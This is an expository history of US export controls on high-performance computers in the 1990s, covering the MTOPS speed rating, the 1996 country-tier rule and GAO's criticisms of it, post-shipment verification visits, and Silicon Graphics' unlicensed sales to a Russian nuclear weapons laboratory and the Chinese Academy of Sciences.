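# Post-shipment verification of US high-performance computers exported in the 1990s

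## How the United States measured, licensed and checked exported supercomputers

Post-shipment verification is a visit to the buyer of an exported item after delivery. The visitor, usually a US official, confirms that the item is where it should be and, as far as practical, that the buyer uses it as declared. In the 1990s the United States relied on these visits to keep track of high-performance computers (HPCs), the machines fast enough to fall under its export controls. The threshold for control was a speed rating, set at 2,000 for most of the period.

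In January 1996 a new rule sorted countries into four tiers by risk and let most computers be exported without a license. Over the next two years, American-built computers that had been exported without licenses were found at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute. Congress responded in late 1997 by ordering a visit to every computer above a set performance level that went to Tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Proposals to track exported AI chips raise the same problem of confirming, after delivery, where a machine is and who runs it.

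### Dual-use goods and the export license

A fast computer is a dual-use good, meaning that it has both commercial and military applications. The same model might be used for weather forecasting or warhead design. American law lets the President require a license for exports that may raise a national security or foreign policy concern, and drop the requirement as concerns change. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, produced most of the evidence on how this worked for computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review of the decision to relax the computer rules, described the whole system as one of managing risk, with some countries and items riskier than others.

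A license is the government's permission for a particular export. The exporter tells the Commerce Department what it wants to ship, who will operate it (the end user) and for what purpose (the end use). Officials can approve the sale, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. They rarely refused to license computers. In fiscal year 1995, the last full one before the 1996 rule, exporters filed 459 applications. Commerce approved 395 and denied one. The other 63 were withdrawn, some perhaps because the exporter expected a refusal.

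The conditions attached to licenses mattered more than the refusals. For a sensitive sale, the end user could have to accept a security safeguard plan. The plan might require the buyer to limit who could use the computer, keep logs for inspection, and admit American officials or the exporter's staff at short notice to examine the programs on it. Some plans could also include remote electronic monitoring. The government had no occasion to ask for these safeguards when a sale needed no license.

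Five agencies had a say.

- The Commerce Department ran the controls on dual-use goods through its Bureau of Export Administration (BXA). It wrote the regulations, issued the licenses and answered for the visits.
- The Defense Department judged military value. It kept a Militarily Critical Technologies List, on which high-performance computing appeared.
- The Energy Department owned the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so its scientists knew what a weapons designer could do with a given machine.
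- The State Department weighed relations with the buyer's country, and staff at its embassies carried out some of the visits.
- The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small separate body until the State Department absorbed it in 1999, looked at exports from the side of arms control and proliferation.

Commerce held that export controls could be effective only above the level of computer that a buyer could get elsewhere without restriction. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) on national security and foreign availability, a companion to the GAO report of the same month and main title, records an objection from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency said that this was Commerce's view alone, that foreign supply was hard to determine, and that American exports of computers and parts helped to create that supply.

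### What a weapons laboratory does with a fast computer

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. A laboratory that is no longer allowed to test warheads must use calculations to judge whether an aging one still works or a modified one would work.

A weapons code is a program that calculates how a device behaves as it detonates. Scientists first run the code on a device their country has already exploded and compare the result with the measurements. A close match gives them some reason to trust the code on a similar case, such as the same warhead after ten years in storage. The further the new case is from anything tested, the less reason they have to trust the code.

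A faster computer can represent more of the physics. It can also repeat the calculation many times, changing one value in each run, to show how much each uncertainty matters. Two-dimensional models of the explosion can make use of computers rated between 2,000 and 10,000, though how much those machines add is unclear. A full three-dimensional model needs a computer rated at around a million.

Nuclear weapons simulations rely on test data, which a faster computer cannot supply. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) pointed out that the first atomic weapons were designed with slide rules and that few countries have such data. They wrote that computing can reduce or eliminate the need for tests in a country that has the data, and can also hide the progress of its weapons program, since a calculation produces no seismic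 signal for others to detect.

The Energy Department put this reasoning into a study in June 1998. The House Committee on National Security had asked Energy and Defense, the previous December, what harm could come from selling Tier 3 countries computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000. According to GAO's account of the study, the gain from a new computer depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on the availability of good test data. That produced an uneven ranking:

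- China stood to gain most, above all under a complete test ban.
- India and Pakistan could now make better use of machines rated between 1,000 and 4,000, because both had collected data from their underground tests of May 1998.
- Russia would gain less. It had a long record of testing, though computers could add to its confidence in its stockpile.
- A country just starting out would probably manage only simple designs, for which a personal computer is enough.

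In the ranking, computers most benefit a country that has tested enough to check its codes but too little to do without them. The same machine is more useful to some laboratories than to others, so no single speed marks the point at which a computer becomes dangerous.

Commerce told GAO that buyers could run many national security applications well enough on low-level equipment that nobody could control, that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, and that computing power was a secondary consideration. When GAO asked for the research behind these claims, Commerce provided only a 1995 Stanford University study that it and Defense had commissioned. But the Defense Department's own list described high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare.

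Outside the nuclear field, neither side had much evidence. GAO found that Defense and other agencies had no information on how particular countries would use HPCs to develop missiles or chemical, biological and conventional weapons. In September 1998 the Defense Department had still not finished its half of the study that the House committee wanted. The case for controls was therefore fairly well argued for nuclear weapons, but the rest was inferred from how American forces used their own computers.

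### MTOPS, the speed rating

The rating is called composite theoretical performance (CTP). It is measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A technical note at the end of Category 4, the computer chapter of the American control list, explains how to calculate it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) set out the version in force during the later 1990s cases. The calculation uses "computing elements", typically the arithmetic units inside a processor, and has three steps.

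The calculation starts with the effective rate R of each element. For an element that does floating-point arithmetic (calculation with decimals and very large or small numbers), R is one divided by the time in microseconds it takes to add or to multiply, whichever gives the higher rate. For an element that handles only whole numbers, R is generally one divided by three times its addition time.

The second step adjusts for word length, the number of bits (WL) in the numbers that the element works on:

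TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

TP is the element's theoretical performance. The bracket equals 1 for 64-bit numbers and two thirds for 32-bit numbers. An imaginary chip runs at 200 million cycles a second and completes one 64-bit addition in each cycle. Each addition takes 0.005 microseconds, so R is 200 and the chip's rating is 200 MTOPS.

The third step combines the elements, in order from the fastest to the slowest:

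CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The first element counts in full. The rating of each later one is multiplied by a factor, C, that depends on how tightly the machine connects its elements. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Computers* list of December 1998 both set C at 0.75 for elements that share memory. The Wassenaar Arrangement is the 33-country body through which the United States and its partners coordinate such lists. If the imaginary chip could also multiply in the same cycle as it adds, it would count as two elements and rate 200 + 0.75 × 200, or 350.

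A real server shows how the line fell. Sun Microsystems' E5000 held up to 14 processors, all sharing memory, and with 14 it had a rating of about 2,700 MTOPS. If each processor counts as one element of value P, then

2,700 = P × (1 + 13 × 0.75) = P × 10.75

and P comes to about 251. Ten processors then give 251 × 7.75, or about 1,950 MTOPS. Eleven give 251 × 8.5, or about 2,130. The same cabinet was on the free side of the 2,000 line with ten processors and on the controlled side with eleven.

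Counting by processor is a simplification, since one chip may contain several computing elements, but it makes little difference here. If each chip has two equal elements, the ten-processor machine comes to about 1,940 and the eleven-processor machine to about 2,130.

For elements that pass data over channels instead of sharing memory, C, the fraction of each added element's rating that counts, falls as the machine grows. With fast enough channels, C is 0.75 up to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 beyond that. A machine with 300 elements of 100 MTOPS each would rate about 14,300, less than half the simple sum of 30,000. The rules do not combine the ratings of computers joined only by an ordinary local network, so fifty workstations on an office network each keep their own low rating, even if they all work on one problem.

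The formula uses the manufacturer's figures for the hardware's peak performance, which was convenient for regulators because nobody had to run a machine to rate it. But as GAO noted, a higher rating means more raw speed in principle and does not give a machine's actual performance on a given application. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory gains little from extra arithmetic units, and two machines with equal ratings can finish the same job hours apart.

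The government later became more critical of the rating itself. In 2006, the Federal Register notice *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced CTP with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The notice described CTP as difficult to calculate and as having "significant shortcomings in the ranking of computers". According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 already rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, several times the figure that had once made a machine subject to a government visit.

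### The controls before 1996

For most of the Cold War, the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, controlled computer exports to the Soviet Union and its allies. Western governments set up the Paris-based group in 1949 to keep technology from those countries. Its members agreed on a common list of controlled goods, and one member could block another's sale. CoCom did not cover sales to the rest of the world. In 1984 the United States and Japan, which made nearly all supercomputers, filled part of that gap with an agreement often called the "supercomputer regime". They agreed to coordinate sales to third countries, and the controls ruled out buyers known to be developing weapons.

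With only two significant suppliers, the arrangement was simple to run, but neither government could comfortably loosen its rules without the other. In 1992 the United States set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, it raised the threshold to 2,000 on its own in 1993, but Japan protested and would accept only 1,500. In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration therefore published a rule setting the American threshold at 1,500, and said that the United States was still seeking agreement on 2,000.

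Computers below the supercomputer level were subject to further thresholds. The 1994 rule distinguished a "validated license", which exporters had to apply for, from a "general license", a standing permission that anyone could use if the shipment met its terms. Machines of up to 260 MTOPS could go to most of the world under a general license. The limit was 1,000 MTOPS for many friendlier countries, or 500 where the US government had nuclear proliferation concerns.

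CoCom ended in March 1994. The next month Commerce introduced another general license, which allowed exports of computers of up to 1,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in formerly proscribed countries, including China. The rules thus distinguished between civilian and military buyers in the same country two years before the better-known reform.

Supercomputers remained under much closer control. Under the January 1995 rules, sales to Japan needed no individual license, while sales to ten close allies, including Britain, France and Germany, did. For another group, including South Korea, Singapore and Sweden, the end user also had to sign a safeguard plan and, for the faster machines, the buyer's government had to provide a certification. Sales to China needed a license, and the policy was generally to refuse it. Commerce also promised to review the thresholds every year, and the first review led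 to the January 1996 rule.

Under the 1994 rule, when the government raised a threshold so that a computer no longer needed a license, the conditions on licenses already granted for such machines lapsed. Foreign buyers who had agreed to those conditions were "no longer bound" by them, although limits on re-export remained. A safeguard plan could therefore expire while the same owner was still using the computer at the same site, because more powerful computers had become widely available.

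### The visit itself

GAO defined a post-shipment verification as an on-site visit, generally by US government officials, to a location to which goods have been shipped. The visitor used the exporter's record of the sale, which gave the end user's name and address, to check whether the computer was there. A missing computer had probably been diverted, meaning transferred to someone other than the declared user. Finding the computer confirmed its location but revealed little about what it was computing.

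Embassy staff and special teams from Commerce headquarters carried out the checks. Embassy staff made 20 checks on computers over three calendar years before the autumn of 1998, according to GAO, and the Commerce teams visited 19 HPC sites in 1997. GAO also found that some companies had listed resellers as end users, and that one had given the end use of several computers as "resale", so an inspector starting from those records had only a dealer's address.

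The visits also needed the host country's consent. Britain, France and Germany, though allies, did not let American officials carry out the checks; their own authorities did them and passed on the results. China allowed no checks before June 1998.

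## The January 1996 rule that let most exports go without a license

President Clinton announced a broad relaxation of computer export controls in October 1995, and the Commerce Department added it to its regulations in January 1996. The general threshold rose only from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS. The bigger change was that above 2,000 MTOPS, the need for a license now depended on the buyer's country and, in about 50 countries, on whether the buyer was civilian.

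### Four tiers and a double threshold

Officials assigned each country to one of four tiers. According to GAO, they weighed signs of weapons programs, membership in non-proliferation agreements, the quality of the country's export controls, its relations with the United States, any UN sanctions against it, and its licensing history.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
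| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland, Hungary and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Vietnam and the former Soviet Union | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or proliferation end users, above 7,000 MTOPS for all others |
| 4 | Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | For almost any computer, and officials presumed they would refuse |

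A proliferation end user is one that works on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on the missiles that carry them. An American company could ship a server rated at 4,000 MTOPS to a Chinese bank without a license, but it needed one to ship the same machine to a Chinese institute that designed missiles. At 8,000 MTOPS, it needed a license for the bank as well.

Hong Kong stayed in Tier 2 after its return to Chinese rule in 1997, so buyers there could get computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS without a license. By September 1997 Hong Kong had received 82 high-performance computers, five more than mainland China. GAO saw a risk if Hong Kong's separate export controls ever weakened. The State Department objected to combining Hong Kong's total with the mainland's because US law required the government to treat Hong Kong as a separate territory in trade.

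### The seller decided whether its customer was civilian

For Tier 3 sales between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the exporter now had to find out who would use the computer and for what, and decide whether either raised a military or proliferation concern, a judgment officials had made before. If it decided that the customer was civilian, it could ship without a license. It kept a record of the date, the end use, and the name and address of the end user and every dealer in between. It reported these sales to Commerce each quarter, so officials might first learn of a sale after the computer was already running.

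Commerce gave companies a list of warning signs and urged them to call when in doubt, but this relied on companies to recognize a suspicious sale. Some industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell military from civilian users in some Tier 3 countries, especially China. Some of that information was sometimes available only to the US government. Sellers also had a commercial reason to conclude that a customer was civilian, because applying for a license could delay or stop the sale.

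After the discoveries at the Russian laboratories Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, Congress partly reversed the decision by requiring companies to notify the Commerce Department before each such sale.

### The Stanford study

When GAO asked officials at five agencies about the basis for the 1996 rule, all five referred it to the Stanford study that Commerce and Defense had commissioned. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) had about three months for that study, *Building on the Basics*, which aimed to find the speed at which controls could still work. Two of them had already written about "controllability" in *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994). The Russian co-authors of that earlier work included Ivan Sofronov, who was head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16.

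Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued that controls on computers make sense only under three conditions:

- Some problem important to national security needs a fast computer.
- Some country of concern has the scientists and the military means to pursue it.
- The computers have features that let governments control them.

They derived a floor and a ceiling for the threshold from these conditions. The floor is the speed of the most powerful computer that governments cannot keep from spreading. The ceiling is the speed at which the first important military applications appear above the floor, because a higher threshold would free the machines those applications need from control.

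They put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found a group of research and development applications above the floor, starting at roughly 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations at about 10,000, including battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship cruise missiles. By their forecast, the floor would overtake the first group within about two years.

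To place the floor they had to say what makes a computer hard to control. They named six factors:

- Size matters because a large machine may need liquid cooling and a special power supply, while a small one runs in an ordinary room and is easy to move.
- Age matters because owners replace computers after a few years and the maker may lose track of the old ones. One vendor of high-end machines said that customers took half of its systems out within four years.
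- Scalability is the ease with which an owner can add processors after the sale.
- The number of units in the field determines how many machines someone has to track. Companies put the point at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from about 200 machines to several thousand.
- Dealers matter because a maker that sells in bulk to resellers may not know who ends up with which machine.
- The price of the smallest version sets the size of the market. Below about half a million dollars, many universities and corporate departments can buy a system out of their own budgets.

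None of the factors had a cutoff. Goodman and colleagues wrote that controllability is a matter of degree and depends on how much time, effort and money people are willing to spend. In practice, they counted a model as uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment, when its maker was replacing it and a second-hand market was forming.

The study's leading examples in 1995 were two American multiprocessor servers, the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge. Several thousand Challenge cabinets were in use, many sold through third parties. Cray and Silicon Graphics were still confident that they knew where nearly all of the cabinets were, but they could not know how many processors each one now held. So although the study classed these machines as "uncontrollable", a visitor could still have gone to the address and found one.

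### Adding processors and linking cheap machines

An owner could upgrade one of these servers by switching it off, inserting a processor board and restarting it. The CS6400 accepted new processors while running. A full configuration might cost over a million dollars, but a small version, below the control threshold, cost a few hundred thousand or less. The ten-processor Sun server in the earlier calculation needed only one more processor to cross 2,000 MTOPS.

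Makers had relied on their service engineers to notice upgrades, so they could miss those that owners made without the engineers. At a September 1998 Senate hearing on GAO's findings, William Reinsch, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of export controls, said a buyer could get a system rated below 1,000 or 2,000 MTOPS without a license and then upgrade it to 5,000 or 6,000. The hearing was printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999).

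GAO asked the agencies about diversions and violations, and they had no evidence that any country of concern had upgraded an American computer in breach of the rules. It still suggested two remedies, which were to judge every machine by the highest speed it could reach or to alter machines bound for Tier 3 so that nobody could expand them. Goodman and Wolcott had already proposed something close to the first in April 1998, in a follow-up study with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. Judging machines this way would bring small, expandable servers under the license requirement from the start, though it would not stop upgrades.

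Clustering, in which a user links ordinary workstations over a network and divides one task among them, raised a different problem. Every component was on open sale and the software was free on the Internet, so a government could control little of it. Goodman and colleagues reported that about 16 workstations could match more tightly integrated machines for a considerable number of applications.

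Communication limited what clusters could do, because the networks between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse, in capacity and delay, than the connections inside a multiprocessor. Clusters therefore did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis. Reinsch's example, in which volunteers joined thousands of computers to break a 56-bit encryption key, was also this kind of work, since each machine could try its own share of the keys. Clusters did poorly on weather prediction and some large systems of equations, where each part of the calculation keeps needing results from the others.

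For that reason the study did not let clusters set the threshold, even though it judged most of them uncontrollable.

### GAO's two criticisms and the replies

GAO reviewed the study in 1998 and found that Goodman and colleagues had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled, and had not estimated what control would cost. They also had not examined how countries of concern could use the machines for military purposes, although their assignment included that question.

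Reinsch defended the study for Commerce by telling the senators that the market from 1996 to 1998 had turned out as the study predicted. Makers had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand more between 5,000 and 10,000. His staff had found second-hand machines above 2,000 MTOPS for sale online in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel. He also held up an IBM chip that would exceed 2,000 MTOPS by itself and was due in products within about a year and a half.

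GAO answered that these were mostly American machines. In its companion report, GAO found that subsidiaries of US companies dominated overseas sales, and that no US exporter could name a Tier 3 sale lost to a foreign maker. Of the three Japanese competitors, two had sold nothing in Tier 3 and the third did not break its figures down by country. One German company had made a few sales. China, India and Russia built their own computers, but in small numbers and of lower quality. India had started partly out of frustration that the conditions on a Cray installed at its weather bureau in 1986 kept other scientists from using it.

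Reinsch thought GAO used the wrong test for foreign availability. The law defines it as supply in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, but a weapons program does not need large-scale supply. He said China needed "four or five, or maybe ten" computers to meet many of its needs. The argument is reasonable, but it also makes each unlicensed sale more serious, because a few machines sold to the wrong customers would be enough to meet those needs.

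According to GAO, American companies exported 3,967 computers above 2,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and September 1997, a number in the range that companies said was difficult to track. Only 220 of them, sold by several companies, went to Tier 3, and officials could have followed that many. But this would not have been enough if a program could buy computers second-hand from Germany or Canada. German and British officials told GAO that they did not enforce American re-export limits on unlicensed machines. Nobody had measured how often such resales happened, and GAO could not establish whether any improper ones had come from Tier 1.

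The study was therefore right about the direction of the market, but its claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable went beyond its evidence. Jeffrey Phillips of GAO told the hearing that the researchers had admitted they did not meet the terms of their own definition. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, asked whether a computer could count as uncontrollable simply because government and industry did not want to pay for controlling it. Harold Johnson, who presented GAO's report, agreed that one could read the definition that way. He would not call the study unreliable, and he thought computers below 2,000 MTOPS probably were widely available.

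The rule did not follow closely from the study. Goodman and colleagues framed their advice as the choice of a single threshold, but the rule set two for the same countries. If machines of 4,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, a limit of 2,000 for military buyers could not work. Officials told GAO that they had chosen 2,000 to be conservative, but they had no minutes or papers showing how they reached that figure. The double threshold also relied on sellers being able to tell military customers from civilian ones, which none of the study's six factors covers.

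The other criticism stands almost untouched. The Defense Department replied that it had taken the security risks into account in 1995 and that the study was "just one of many inputs". GAO asked for the rest and received little:

- an intelligence ranking of countries by general proliferation activity, with nothing on computers
- a technical study from the Institute for Defense Analyses
- references to Defense analyses for which nobody produced a document
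- mention of an Internet search whose results nobody had kept

The National Security Council, which chaired the interagency process, refused to meet GAO, so some further analysis may exist. But the applications Defense listed were American. A former Defense official in charge of counterproliferation policy said his department had done no threat assessment because nobody had assigned it one.

Goodman and colleagues had acknowledged the gap, attributed it to a lack of government data, and recommended collecting that data. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories already had information on how other countries could use such computers to design nuclear weapons. Commerce told GAO that this information had played no part in the decision.

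Another argument for the rule was independent of controllability. Reinsch testified that the Defense Department itself had proposed the policy. As he understood its reasoning, the armed forces needed the best computers but accounted for less than a tenth of the makers' business. The companies funded their research through exports, so restricting exports would eventually leave the Pentagon with worse machines. GAO's two criticisms do not address this reasoning. However, it supports looser controls in general and does not justify choosing 7,000 MTOPS over 5,000 or 10,000.

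### Fewer licenses, more exports and incomplete records

In fiscal year 1997, exporters filed only 125 license applications for computers and withdrew more than half of them. Commerce issued 42 licenses, down from 395 in fiscal year 1995. Over the same two years, exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 machines to 3,330. The 1995 figure counts machines above 1,500 MTOPS and the 1997 figure only those above 2,000, so the real increase was larger. GAO cautioned that the rule change might not explain all of it. Faster processors were also pushing ordinary business servers above the threshold.

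Exporters shipped almost 96 percent of the computers without an individual license. Tier 1 countries received 72 percent of the machines, and Tier 3 countries received 220, or about 5.5 percent.

| Tier 3 buyer, January 1996 to September 1997 | Machines | With an individual license |
|---|---|---|
| China | 77 | 0 |
| Israel | 48 | 18 |
| Russia | 28 | 1 |
| India | 19 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 13 | 1 |

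The sellers had treated all 96 machines exported to China and India as civilian sales. China's averaged about 3,100 MTOPS. Johnson told the senators that each of the 96 was rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, which overlaps the range that the Energy Department later thought useful to Indian weapons designers. GAO did not examine how the buyers were using the machines.

Without a license file, the government relied mainly on the exporter's records to learn where a computer had gone, and companies kept these records differently. One company named a single dealer in its reports, although its staff told GAO that it used many and that some of its foreign customers resold the computers to users it did not know. The company that had given "resale" as an end use collected its end-use statements from dealers instead of from the computers' users. A third company also sold through resellers but could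 still find out who had its computers, because its contracts required resellers to identify the final customer and obtain a statement from that customer.

GAO took its counts, including its count of 77 computers going to China, from data that companies had reported to Commerce, and it did not check the data for completeness.

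## Silicon Graphics and the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory

In September 1996 Silicon Graphics, a California computer maker, shipped four servers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. The company treated the buyer as civilian and did not apply for a license. A few weeks later the US government blocked sales of similar machines by two competitors that had applied.

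### The applications that Washington returned

Chelyabinsk-70 and its counterpart Arzamas-16 belonged to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which was trying to buy American computers. Convex Computer Corporation, a subsidiary of Hewlett-Packard, applied in November 1995 to sell three. In February 1996 a New York Times editorial by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington research group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, made the proposed sales public. IBM then filed its own application. The figures below come from the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*.

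| Seller | MTOPS | Price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 4,564 | $3.8 million | Chelyabinsk-70; from May 1996, an institute of the same ministry in Moscow |
| Convex | 1,630 | $1.5 million | Arzamas-16; Convex withdrew the application in May 1996 |
| Convex | 1,870 | $2.6 million | Arzamas-16; Convex withdrew the application in May 1996 |
| IBM | 780 | Not published | Arzamas-16 |

The stated purposes were environmental modeling and nuclear safety. Three of the four machines were below 2,000 MTOPS, but GAO told a House subcommittee in April 1997 that, regardless of speed, an exporter needed a license for any item it knew the buyer would use in work on nuclear explosives. Officials also worried that Arzamas-16 could raise the IBM machine's speed from 780 MTOPS to 7,000 or more by adding processors.

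In early summer 1996 the Minister of Atomic Energy, Viktor Mikhailov, wrote to the US Secretary of Energy about a much faster machine, the Convex SPP 2000, which no company had yet applied to sell him. The manufacturer told GAO that the SPP 2000 could reach 22,275 MTOPS. When the Energy Secretary asked what the computers were for, Mikhailov replied that the SPP 2000 would help to maintain Russia's nuclear stockpile and that the others were for civilian work. According to the Wisconsin Project, his candor about the SPP 2000 made the other computers harder to approve.

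The applications reached a White House meeting in mid-October. The Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had voted against the remaining Convex sale, and Defense and Energy had voted against IBM's. Commerce took no position on either, although Convex had said it would accept a security plan. Commerce then returned the applications "without action", which blocks a sale without formally denying it, and told the companies that it had too little information about the end use. In December the State Department was more direct, telling the Russian ministry that the sales conflicted with US policy against exports that support nuclear weapons.

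### A sale for pollution research

In its charging letters against Silicon Graphics, the Bureau of Export Administration (2001) dated the shipment to about September 22, 1996, about three weeks before the White House meeting. The company used General License G-CTP, the standing permission for computer sales under the January 1996 rule. Around January 5, 1997, it sent memory upgrades under the same permission, by then renamed License Exception CTP.

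According to *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997), the four servers cost $650,000 in total. The buyer had said it would use them for "modeling of earth water pollution caused by extension of radioactive substance", atmospheric modeling, and research on nuclear power plant safety. IBM and Convex had given much the same purposes in the applications that the government returned.

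Nobody in Washington appears to have noticed the sale until Mikhailov announced it at a press conference on January 13, 1997. He said the laboratories now had machines ten times more powerful than any Russia had owned before, and that these would help keep the arsenal safe and reliable without nuclear tests. According to Tech Monitor, he added that the aim was not to make the weapons more destructive. The Wisconsin Project reported that he also spoke of designing new warheads by simulation.

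No American check had found the computers. According to a statement at a 1997 U.S. Senate hearing, they became known through Mikhailov. The Commerce Department should eventually have received a record of the sale in the company's quarterly report. But if that record named an institute for technical physics and gave water pollution as the end use, the sale would have looked civilian to anyone who did not recognize the institute.

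Mikhailov had little reason to hide the purchase. His ministry claimed that American negotiators had led Russia to expect computer technology in return for signing the test ban, a claim the Clinton administration denied. Outlook India's *Access Denied* quoted Vladislav Petrov, the ministry's head of information, as complaining that Indian officials had warned the Russians that they "would be cheated".

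### What the company knew and what it could have known

Two days after the press conference, Silicon Graphics sent Commerce a memorandum claiming that the machines were exempt from licensing. By February 18 it had softened its position. In a public statement, Silicon Graphics (1997) admitted "errors in judgment", saying its staff had not asked the right questions or referred the sale to senior management. Edward McCracken, the chief executive, took responsibility but maintained that the company believed it had complied with the law.

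Bill Kelly, a Silicon Graphics vice president, gave a more specific defense in the Risk Report's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*. He said the company had sold through a Canadian-owned distributor in Moscow and had not known that Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site. The order listed the buyer as the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. According to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997), the company took it for an ordinary scientific institute and did not realize it was Chelyabinsk-70. The company had also checked that the institute was not on the Denied Parties List, the government's list of barred buyers.

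Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project, did not believe this. In *Testimony*, Milhollin (1997) pointed the House subcommittee to the *Russian Defense Business Directory*, a guide for American exporters that Commerce had published in May 1995. Its entry for Chelyabinsk-70 listed the product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and the civilian product line as not applicable. He added that Silicon Graphics had a sales office in Moscow with Russian staff, and that newspapers had reported its competitors' attempts to sell to the same laboratories. An export manager at Hewlett-Packard told the Risk Report that his company would have filed an application for that type of buyer.

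The directory is strong evidence that the company could easily have identified its customer, but it does not show that anyone involved in the sale had read it. That gap was less important under the export rules, which defined knowledge to include having reason to know. A Commerce spokesperson told Diamond that checking the Denied Parties List was necessary but not sufficient, and that the company should have called if it was unsure.

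Commerce had also made it harder for exporters to recognize such buyers. According to Milhollin, the administration's nuclear experts asked Commerce early in 1996 to send computer makers a list of sensitive nuclear sites in Russia and China, and it refused because it did not want to name sites in friendly countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *Of Supercomputers And National Security* gave a different reason, that such a list would reveal intelligence. Commerce's directory had already named Chelyabinsk-70, so neither reason is a strong one for withholding this laboratory's name.

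### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

Silicon Graphics had made a larger unlicensed sale several months earlier, in the spring of 1996, when it shipped a 16-processor Power Challenge XL, rated at about 6,000 MTOPS, to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A World Bank loan paid for it. The company promoted the machine as the most powerful of its type in China. The Academy made it the center of a new network, which it said was open to all the country's major scientific and technological institutes.

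Joseph Dinucci, the company's head of corporate marketing, confirmed the sale to Milhollin in February 1997. In the Risk Report's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer*, he called the company "very comfortable" with the sale and said it had needed no license, but did not explain why. The 6,000-MTOPS computer could legally be sold without a license only if the Academy was a civilian end user.

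The Wisconsin Project argued that it was not, and cited Chinese government publications. In the 1970s the Academy had helped develop the flight computer of the DF-5, a missile that can reach American cities. Its institutes had worked on rocket propellant, warhead heat shields, and membranes for enriching uranium. One institute had studied the effects of underground nuclear tests. Milhollin concluded that any Chinese weapons designer could now use the computer over the network.

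He inferred that last step from the network's advertised openness and gave no example of a weapons designer using it. His evidence about the Academy's past is stronger, but some of it was twenty years old, and the Academy was also China's main body for basic science. An organization with dozens of institutes and one shared computer is hard to classify as civilian or military. Representative Duncan Hunter, who chaired the April 1997 hearing, thought the classification pointless because, he argued, the Russian or Chinese military could command access to any computer that a civilian agency had imported (Odessey 1997, *U.S. Supercomputer Sale to Russia Raises Alarm in Congress*).

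### How many machines, and how fast

Accounts of the Russian sale disagree on the number of computers. McChesney (1997), in *Supercomputers To Russia*, reported two small systems. The Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers* reported that Mikhailov had announced two machines for Arzamas-16. Other reports gave totals of five or six for both laboratories because they included IBM computers. Silicon Graphics resolved the question for Chelyabinsk-70 when it admitted, in its settlement with the government, that it had exported four Challenge L systems there.

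The speeds are harder to reconcile. Published figures range from 3,000 to 4,400 MTOPS per machine, but Diamond gave a little over 4,400 for all four combined. The company's memorandum to Commerce helps explain the difference. Two of the servers had eight processors and two had four, and the laboratory could expand any of them to 4,400 MTOPS.

The formula for machines with shared memory makes it possible to check these numbers, on the assumption that the Chinese and Russian servers used the same processor. If the Academy's 16 processors rated 6,000 MTOPS and each counts as one element of value P, then

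6,000 = P × (1 + 15 × 0.75) = P × 12.25

and P comes to about 490. Silicon Graphics had announced plans to expand the Academy's machine to 36 processors and more than 13,000 MTOPS, and the formula gives 13,350. An eight-processor server at Chelyabinsk-70 comes to about 3,060 and a four-processor one to about 1,590. Two of each add up to 9,300, close to the 9,000 or so that GAO calculated for the laboratory if it joined all four in a cluster. The figure of 4,400 fits a single server with about twelve processors. Diamond's total was therefore probably the maximum for one machine.

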